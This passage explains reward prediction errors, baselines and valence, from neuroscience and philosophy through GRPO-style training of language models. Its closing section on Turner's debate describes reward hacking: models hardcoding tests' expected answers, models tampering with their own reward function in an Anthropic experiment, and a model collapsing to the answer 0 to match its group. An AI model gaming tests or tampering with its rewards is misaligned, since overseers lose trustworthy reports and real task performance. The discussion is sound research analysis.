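Thomas (2025), in *Qualia Optimization*, sets out an argument for the error view based on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Thomas assumes for the sake of argument that programs have experiences. If the temporal-difference error does the same job in a program as dopamine does in a brain, positive errors might feel to the program as a rise in dopamine feels to a person. This supports the error view only if a rise in dopamine feels good.

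### Where the zero point lies

If pleasure is reward, some level of reward must separate pleasure from suffering. Suppose that level is zero, and a program chooses forever between an action with a reward of 6 and another with a reward of 4. If a programmer subtracts 10 from every reward, the rewards become −4 and −6. The first action is still better, and once the program has adjusted its estimates, it behaves as before. But on this view, its experience has gone from pleasant to unpleasant.

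The errors return to what they were. Adding a constant d to every reward raises every value by d + γd + γ²d and so on, which comes to d/(1 − γ). The new error is:

(r + d) + γ(V(next) + d/(1 − γ)) − (V(now) + d/(1 − γ)) = r + γV(next) − V(now)

All the terms with d cancel. Before the program adjusts its values, subtracting 10 lowers each error by 10. On Daswani and Leike's definition, the change therefore causes temporary unhappiness.

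Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that the learner can end. If each step gives a reward of −1, the learner should finish quickly. If the programmer adds 2 to each reward, the learner gains 1 per step and should stay as long as it can. This suggests a natural zero point, at which an agent would neither prolong its life nor cut it short. But a simple program has no concept of its own end, and a person who knew exactly when they would die could still tell pleasure from pain.

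The proposal also assumes that the end itself is worth zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 2s is worth 20, so the programmer could add 2 to the reward at every step before the last and 20 to the reward at the last step. The learner would finish as quickly as before, but its rewards along the way would now be positive.

We could also look at how fast an agent works. For example, someone might have to press a stiff lever to leave a room. Pressing it in T seconds takes an effort of 1/T, and for each second of delay they lose ρ, the reward per second they would get outside. The effort and lost reward add up to 1/T + ρT, which is lowest when T = 1/√ρ. If the reward outside is 1 per second, they should take one second, and if it is 4, half a second. If it is zero or negative, they have no reason to press the lever.

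Judging from speed whether life outside is good assumes that being in the room is worth zero. Someone who gets −5 per second inside and −4 outside would press just as fast as someone who gets 0 inside and 1 outside. Their speed shows only that they prefer to be outside, and a person escaping severe pain into milder pain can move very quickly.

The error seems to have a less arbitrary zero than the reward does, because zero error is where a learning update changes direction. In later slides, also called *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas shows that this zero can be moved too. A program can add 5 to every error it stores and subtract 5 whenever it uses one. It learns and acts exactly as before, but the stored errors now add up to a much larger total. The same trick works with rewards. Thomas thinks that what a system feels should not depend on how it stores its numbers.

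Thomas therefore considers measuring how much an update changes the probability of an action. If the probability rises from 50% to 60%, the update has multiplied it by 1.2, no matter how the program stores its rewards and errors. He thinks this is more promising than adding up rewards or errors, but says it isn't clear how to define reinforcement in general.

This measure also depends on the baseline. In the earlier policy example, a baseline of 8 reversed the update that followed a reward of 6. If reinforcement made an experience good, receiving that reward would be a good experience for a program without the baseline and a bad one for a program with it, even though both programs learn the same thing on average.

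### Wanting, liking and learning

The word "reward" may cover several things that can occur separately in the brain. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure of a reward, from wanting, its pull on behaviour, and both from learning to predict it. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, reviews the evidence and proposes why animals have both liking and wanting.

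Researchers usually measure liking in animals by how their faces and mouths move in response to different tastes. According to Dayan, opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine, change these reactions, but raising or lowering dopamine barely affects them. Wanting, by contrast, depends heavily on dopamine. He notes reports that people with an addiction can strongly want a drug that they no longer much like.

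If liking survives large changes in dopamine, the pleasure of a sweet taste can't depend on a prediction error carried by dopamine. Thomas acknowledges in his slides that this also weakens the functionalist argument for the error view, because the human experience that accompanies dopamine may be closer to desire than to pleasure. The evidence doesn't rule out an error signal carried by some other chemical. An animal's facial reactions are also still behaviour, and Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks to distinguish what he measures from the feelings that people report.

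Experimenters can also separate the taste of food from its nutritional effects by letting an animal lick one liquid while a tube delivers another directly into its stomach. Dayan concludes from such work that taste determines how much the animal likes the food immediately, while the gut's slower response determines how much the animal comes to want it.

He proposes that liking is an early guess at what the gut will report. Digestion takes so long that an animal would struggle to work out which food had done it good. A pleasant taste gives it a provisional answer straight away. Mathematically, this is the potential-based shaping described earlier, with the guess as the potential Φ. Without discounting, the error becomes:

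error = r + Φ(next) − Φ(now) + V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the nutritional benefit, which arrives during digestion. The guess rises at the first taste and falls back to zero when the gut reports. Dayan simulated three foods, and a simplified version gives these errors the first time an animal unexpectedly tastes each one:

| Food | Guess from taste | Nutrition | Error at the taste | Error at digestion | Value in the end |
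|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Very sweet, no nutrition | 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Not sweet, very nutritious | 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 2 |

Dayan compares liking to a loan that wanting has to repay. An animal should quickly come to seek out very sweet food and later lose interest in it, while its interest in nutritious but bland food should grow slowly. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this in an experiment.

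On this account, liking is one part of the error, and it remains even when the animal knows what is coming. Once the animal fully expects the moderately sweet food, the moment before the taste has a value of 1. The guess still rises by 1 at the first taste, but subtracting the earlier value of 1 leaves an error of 0. This could explain why a familiar breakfast still tastes good.

Taken literally, though, the same formula would make digestion unpleasant, because the guess falls during digestion by as much as it rose before. Dayan was trying to explain how liking helps animals learn, and he doesn't discuss whether people feel this fall. His account does fit the finding that sucralose, a sweetener without calories, released as much dopamine in the lower striatum as ordinary sugar did. The account predicts this because the guess is part of the prediction error.

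### Motivation and pleasure

People can also feel drawn to something unpleasant. In the introduction to his *Valence series*, Steven Byrnes describes a brain signal he calls valence. When a thought such as "I could open the window" comes to mind, positive valence keeps it there and may lead to action. Negative valence makes the brain drop the thought and look for another.

Byrnes distinguishes valence from hedonic tone, which is how pleasant an experience is. Someone who is cold may go upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the climb, but the thought of getting the sweater has positive valence because it includes the warmth to come. During a back massage, both valence and hedonic tone are positive. He thinks valence and hedonic tone feel different and come from different signals in different parts of the brain.

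Byrnes describes valence as a mixture of reward and value, since it can respond directly to pain or food but can also depend on what the person expects. Valence therefore differs from prediction error too. If someone climbs the stairs to get a sweater and knows exactly what both will be like, the climb produces no error, although it has positive valence and is mildly unpleasant. Byrnes supports these distinctions mostly with everyday examples, which make them plausible but don't show that the brain has a single valence signal.

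In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Butlin suggests that for a signal to make an experience feel good or bad, it must pick out something happening or imagined, such as touching a bruise, and motivate a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as stopping. The signal should probably also feed into further thinking instead of causing the action directly. It must also be conscious, which none of the other conditions guarantees.

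These conditions rule out some cases that seem obvious. Suppose a simple neural network processes an input, and a training program then uses a reward to adjust the network's connections. The reward arrives too late to affect how the network processed that input, so Butlin argues that the network didn't evaluate the input as good or bad. This holds whether the training program uses the reward alone or subtracts the expected reward first. A later reward could play a part in an experience if the system received it as information and used it to decide what to do next.

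Butlin also thinks that a system may not need to be learning to have good or bad experiences. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, evaluates possible future positions during a game, and these evaluations affect its moves even when it receives no rewards and makes no updates. He treats this as a possible case to examine further, and doesn't claim that AlphaGo feels anything.

### Expectations inside the reward

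So far, expectations have entered the calculation after the reward, but they could also be part of the reward itself. De Font Reaulx's slides describe a related puzzle: theorists want reward to be both a simple signal for updating behaviour and the thing an agent ultimately tries to achieve. A designer can use a separate number for each purpose.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did this in computer simulations. An objective reward measured how well an agent did its task. The agent itself learned from a subjective reward with three parts:

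subjective reward = w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expected value) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration)

The aspiration is the agent's target level, and each weight lies between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the weights that led agents to collect the most objective reward over their lifetimes.

The agent then subtracts its expectation from this subjective reward to update its estimates. If w₂ is positive, the expectation therefore counts twice. Suppose three agents are used to a reward of 10, and it falls to 6. Each reward ends the task, so no future value is involved. The first agent uses only the objective reward. The second adds a comparison with its expectation, and the third adds a comparison with a fixed aspiration of 10, both with full weight.

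| Agent | Subjective reward at first | Error at first | Subjective reward in the end | Error in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 6 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds a comparison with its expectation | 2 | −8 | 6 | 0 |
| Adds a comparison with an aspiration of 10 | 2 | −8 | 2 | 0 |

All three errors return to zero, but the agent with the aspiration keeps getting less subjective reward from the same 6. With an aspiration of 15, its subjective reward would be 6 − 9 = −3 every time. An agent can therefore be permanently dissatisfied without being surprised. Neither the objective reward nor the prediction error would show this dissatisfaction.

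Dubey and colleagues found that agents with the extra terms learned faster and performed significantly better than ordinary agents in a wide range of environments. The advantage was greatest when rewards were rare or changed over time. Comparisons helped mainly by making agents explore. In the earlier example, a learner that started with estimates of 0 got stuck on a lever that gave a reward of 4 and never tried the one that gave 6. With an aspiration of 10, the first lever's subjective reward is 4 − 6 = −2, so its estimate drops below 0 and the learner tries the other lever. The subjective reward there is 6 − 4 = +2, so the learner stays with it.

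These agents were also less happy. They did worse when their aspirations rose too high, and they remained dissatisfied without learning any better when many options were nearly equal. Dubey and colleagues suggest that similar mechanisms could help explain why people keep wanting more, even when their lives are going well. The simulations show that dissatisfaction can be useful to a learner, but they can't show that evolution gave people this reward function for that reason.

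Whether the ambitious agent is "less happy" depends on which number in the simulation represents happiness. If the agent puts full weight on the reward and on a fixed aspiration of 10, its subjective reward is 10 less than twice the objective reward. The best policy in a continuing task is the same for both rewards. If happiness is the subjective reward, the ambitious agent is worse off than an agent with only the objective reward whenever that reward is below 10. If happiness is the prediction error, both agents average zero once they know what to expect.

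## Reward baselines in the training of language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. The model writes an answer to a prompt, such as a maths problem, and a program scores the answer. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The scores change these probabilities through the same kind of policy-gradient update as in the earlier two-action examples, so the baseline again helps determine whether a reward makes an answer more or less likely.

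One standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic to predict the reward. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute because it replaces the critic with an average reward.

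### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example by checking it against the known solution.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. In the original version, it then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary.
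5. The result becomes the signal for every token in that answer.

Without the division in step 4, three groups of four answers give these signals:

| Rewards | Mean | Signal for each of the first three answers | Signal for the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.825 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | −0.025 | +0.075 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the first group, the last answer earns a reward of 0.6, but the update makes it less likely. In the second group, the last answer earns only 0.2 and becomes more likely. The third group produces no update, although every answer in it is good.

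Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of the signals but not their signs. The signals for the last answers in the first two groups become about −1.73 and +1.73, so a gap of 0.1 between poor answers has as much effect as a gap of 0.3 between good ones. Some later versions of GRPO skip this division.

The proof that a baseline cancels out on average requires the baseline to be the same whichever action the learner takes. GRPO's mean does depend on the action, because it includes the reward of the answer being scored. This is harmless because it shrinks every signal by the same proportion, as a lower learning rate would. In a group of four, subtracting the mean of all the rewards gives three quarters of what subtracting the mean of the other three would give. For the answer with a reward of 0.6, that is ¾ × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.225.

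*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that the signals in a group always add up to zero, so the model learns only from prompts where the rewards differ. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a signal of +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. If seven are right, they get +0.125 each and the wrong one gets −0.875. Once all eight are right, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing more from that prompt.

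### An expectation calculated outside the model

A critic makes its prediction before the outcome, but GRPO computes its mean only after the program has scored all the model's answers. The language model never receives that mean, so a signal of −0.225 isn't evidence that the model expected a better score.

The group's mean is a rough estimate of the average reward the model would earn on that prompt. The answer worth 0.6 would get a signal of +0.375 if the other three answers earned 0.1 each. Garg and colleagues note that the group's mean falls below the model's true average about half the time, and every signal in the group is then too high.

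A critic can also revise its prediction partway through an answer, so that a mistake produces a negative error where it occurs, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same signal. As Mishra and colleagues explain, if one good step leads to the right solution, GRPO reinforces the filler and the detours just as strongly. Comparing answers helps a little, because if all four answers in a group open with the same words, the signals for those words add up to zero.

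The lack of a critic matters more in tasks with several stages. Suppose a model averages a reward of 6 in each of two stages, and on one attempt it gets 10 in the first and 4 in the second. GRPO compares the total of 14 with the average total of 12 and gives both stages a signal of +2. A critic that predicted 6 for the second stage would give that stage a signal of 4 − 6 = −2. GRPO can therefore reinforce poor choices in the second stage because the first stage went well.

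### Learning from only right or only wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the updates that encourage right answers from those that discourage wrong ones. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems, with eight answers to each problem. Right answers earned a reward of +1 and wrong answers −1. One version of each model learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones.

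For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers then estimated how many test problems the model could solve in one attempt, and how many it could solve at least once in 256 attempts:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

With one attempt at each problem, the model that learned only from its wrong answers did almost as well as the models that learned from both right and wrong answers. The model that learned only from its right answers also improved with one attempt, but with 256 attempts at each problem it solved fewer problems than before training.

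Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how softmax distributes probability. Suppose the model gives "6" a 50% chance of being the next token, "7" 30% and "2" 20%. It picks "6", which is wrong. With a signal of −1 and a learning rate of 1, the logit of "6" falls by 0.5, while those of "7" and "2" rise by 0.3 and 0.2. The update favours the alternatives that were already most likely. If the model instead picks "7" and gets a signal of +1, the logits of "6" and "2" both fall, even if "2" would have started another correct solution. Repeated updates of this kind can leave the model with only one way of solving a problem.

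Training on wrong answers alone also did well on AIME 2025, a harder maths contest. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 53.3% of the problems, compared with 50% after GRPO and 46.7% without training. But the contest has only 30 problems, so the model solved just one more than after GRPO and two more than without training.

Zhu and colleagues write that GRPO's signal keeps the sign of the original reward. This is true of their rewards, because the mean of a group of +1s and −1s can't be above +1 or below −1. With graded rewards, the sign can change, as it does for the answer worth 0.6.

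In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison by changing only GRPO's baseline. Right answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. If the baseline is fixed at 0, wrong answers give a signal of 0, so the model learns only from right ones. Fixing it at 1 instead gives right answers a signal of 0, so the model learns only from wrong ones. In theory, both baselines should push the model in the same direction on average.

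The results agreed with the theory. Whether Rahman and colleagues trained on 8 or 1,024 science problems, the two fixed baselines led to about the same single-attempt accuracy as ordinary GRPO.

These findings mostly fit together. The two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained only on right answers and the other only on wrong answers, also scored within two percentage points of each other with one attempt per problem, and the large gap appeared only with many attempts. The results for Qwen3-4B are harder to explain. Learning only from right answers did not improve the model, while learning only from wrong answers raised its single-attempt accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%.

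The training procedure might explain part of the disagreement. The baseline proof assumes that the answers come from the current version of the model, as they always did in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 prompts into smaller batches of 256, so most of their updates used answers from a slightly older version. Rahman and colleagues also suspect that clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model, affected the earlier results.

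### Wrong answers with a positive signal

Garg and colleagues were concerned about groups like the one with rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, where training makes a poor answer more likely because the others are worse. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to a problem and rate how likely each was to be correct. The reward was positive if the model rated the correct solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise.

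In one of their examples, the model rated the wrong solution higher and earned −1. The group's mean was −1.125, as it would be if seven answers earned −1 and one earned −2. The signal was the reward minus the mean, −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125, so the update encouraged a wrong judgement. In one batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures that received a positive signal.

CoRPO, an alternative to GRPO, doesn't let the baseline fall below the lowest reward for an acceptable answer, which was 0 in this task. The wrong judgement then gets a signal of −1. When the group's mean is above 0, CoRPO works like GRPO.

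| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem used in training. Garg and colleagues emphasise that it did better on the other kind, but one of those gains was only 0.2 percentage points.

Encouraging the better of two failed answers is progress if an answer with a reward of −1 really is closer to being right than one with −2. Garg and colleagues are mainly concerned with graders that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones but give unreliable partial scores.

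A higher baseline also changes less than the signs suggest. Take the group with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and fix the baseline at 0.5. The signals become −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.3, so every answer counts as a failure. Now suppose that these are the only four answers the model can give, each with a probability of 25%. Lowering one answer's logit raises the others, so the last answer's logit changes by:

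−0.3 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = +0.075

The logits of the other three each change by −0.025. These are exactly the changes that GRPO's own baseline produces.

A real language model can give a vast number of answers besides the ones sampled. GRPO's baseline makes the signals add up to zero, which leaves the logits of the unsampled answers unchanged. With the baseline of 0.5, the signals add up to −1.5, which raises the logit of each unsampled answer in proportion to its probability. The higher baseline therefore makes the model more likely to give an answer outside the sample.

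### The balance of upward and downward updates

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied this balance in *Don't Let Gains FADE* by training models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming problems. They used GRPO's signals without dividing by the standard deviation, then divided only the negative ones by a number δ. The upward and downward updates balance when δ is 1. A δ of 0.5 doubles every negative signal, so the −0.225 in the first group becomes −0.45.

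A language model's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens. In experiments, giving more weight to successes made entropy collapse as the model concentrated on a few solutions, while giving more weight to failures raised entropy.

Rare tokens should get only a tiny push from each failure, because the push is proportional to their probability. But developers commonly use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the change to each parameter. Decugis and colleagues calculate that Adam moves all unsampled tokens by about the same amount, however unlikely they were. Giving failures a little extra weight can help a model that has become too narrow, but too much spreads probability over nonsensical tokens and undoes earlier learning.

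They recommend starting with balanced updates and giving failures more weight only if entropy collapses. Their method, FADE, does this automatically and shifts its focus between harder and easier problems as the model improves. FADE beat the best fixed weightings on a set of programming problems, whether the model had one attempt or many.

Decugis and colleagues also warn against treating high entropy as a sign of varied answers, because models with higher entropy tended to produce less varied output in their experiments. This weakens part of the explanation by Zhu and colleagues, who thought that learning from wrong answers kept solutions varied by keeping entropy high. The results that Zhu and colleagues found over 256 attempts don't depend on that explanation.

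The same reasoning applies to critics. Decugis and colleagues predict that entropy will rise if a critic overestimates reward, because most signals will be negative, and collapse if it underestimates reward. They haven't tested this prediction, but it resembles the earlier finding by Chung and colleagues that low baselines make learners commit too soon.

### Signals inside models that resemble prediction errors

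Although GRPO calculates its baseline outside the model, a language model may still predict rewards internally. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such predictions in Llama 3 70B. In their main task, the model chose left or right, arrived at one of two places, and chose again to get a reward. The prompt recorded its earlier choices and rewards, and the model improved over 30 rounds. Its parameters didn't change, so it learned entirely from the prompt.

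A standard temporal-difference learner predicted the model's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards. Demircan and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the learner's temporal-difference error, so the two shared about a third of their variation.

Switching this feature off made the model earn less and behave less like the temporal-difference learner, while switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make its choices less like the learner's. In a second task, the model predicted how a separate program would move through a grid. Switching off four error-like features made its predictions worse, but switching off unrelated features had very little effect.

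This is good evidence that the features help the model learn from rewards in its prompt. Llama developed them by learning to predict text, which suggests that a system can represent something like a reward prediction error without being trained on rewards. Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when the model learned, without rewards, which items in a sequence tended to follow each other. This roughly parallels dopamine's response to unexpected neutral cues.

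In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a language model would answer a maths problem correctly, based on the model's internal activity as it worked on the problem. Less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough for this prediction, and the researchers called these units value neurons.

Researchers identified "dopamine neurons" in a language model, whose activity followed changes in the model's chance of success. To measure that chance, they stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer many times. If it succeeded in 40% of these attempts before a paragraph and 80% after it, the prediction error was about +0.4. They used only changes larger than 0.3, so the results don't show whether the neurons track smaller ones.

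Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero cut the model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. The researchers also tested the model on factual questions for one of these layers, and its accuracy barely changed.

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Some of the neurons they switched off may be unusually active for other reasons, and losing those could disrupt reasoning in general. The value neurons also predicted success only moderately well before the model started to answer. They averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while question length alone scored 0.62.

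The researchers used signals from the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible continuations after each paragraph. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. This selection changed what the model wrote without changing its parameters.

The results so far concern how models use error-like signals within a prompt or an answer. Neither paper shows that these internal signals drive the parameter updates in training. GRPO uses only the rewards and the answers, so an internal prediction could affect training only by changing what the model writes. To test for a more direct role, researchers would need to alter the signal during training and see whether the model learns something different, as optogenetic experiments did with dopamine.

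### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the way training works doesn't support the common claim that reinforcement learning gives a model the goal of getting reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. If a robot earns reward for picking up rubbish, training might strengthen a tendency to look for rubbish, a habit of searching certain rooms, or a plan to get reward. All three could produce the same behaviour during training. Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes the model, and thought that a trained model was unlikely to have reward as its main goal.

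Subtracting a baseline separates reward from learning even further. In a GRPO update, an answer's reward matters only relative to the rewards of the other answers in its group, and the model didn't see those answers while writing this one.

A baseline doesn't determine what a model will come to pursue, because updates still push towards higher reward on average. If working out what the grader rewards earns more than doing the task properly, answers that use this strategy will tend to score above the group's mean and become more likely. A baseline therefore can't prevent a model from learning to seek reward, although it makes it harder to argue that every reward directly strengthens that goal.

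Turner's critics similarly argued that a capable model that understands its situation could choose whatever it expects to earn reward. Whenever that differs from doing the task, this strategy would score higher, so training should gradually favour it. Turner's supporters replied that training can strengthen only what a model tries. They gave the example of someone who has never taken cocaine, who doesn't learn to seek it and may avoid it because they care about other things. The critics answered that this would keep a model from learning to seek reward only if doing the task almost always earned the most reward during training. They also thought the comparison with people was weak, because human goals may not come from reward learning alone.

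Other researchers accepted much of the argument but thought it was already familiar. Some wanted a clearer distinction between what the training algorithm maximises and what the trained model pursues. Developers select algorithms because they produce high rewards, but the resulting models may have different goals, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

The debate returned when language models began reward hacking. A model might write a program that contains the tests' expected answers instead of solving the problem. Many people asked whether this proved Turner wrong. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner thought nearly all known cases were specification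 gaming.

Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model when its final answer matched the most common one in its group, whether or not it was right. After long training, the model gave 0 as the final answer to unrelated science questions. In one response, it reasoned its way to the correct result, 68.4 grams, but still answered 0. Every answer in the group agreed, so all of them earned the full reward. Because the rewards were equal, GRPO's learning signal was zero, and nothing in the reward pushed the model away from this habit. It is hard to infer a goal from this behavior. The model may have been trying to match the other answers, or training may simply have made 0 an increasingly likely ending.

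As evidence about reward optimisation, Turner cited a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model, step by step, towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive to tamper with rewards in that model, but it is only weak evidence about much more capable agents. A model could also choose its answers for the sake of reward without tampering with it.

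Turner has since withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a system would form other goals before it had a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so that stage could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking models more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them unless developers aim for it.

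It is hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it is a reward optimiser. If it writes that an action will get a higher reward, it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be repeating what it has read about AI, or using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. A better test would have the model choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. Turner says he would count a model as a reward optimiser if it reliably chose the reward across many kinds of task, tried to influence the reward signal itself, and had learned to do so in ordinary training.
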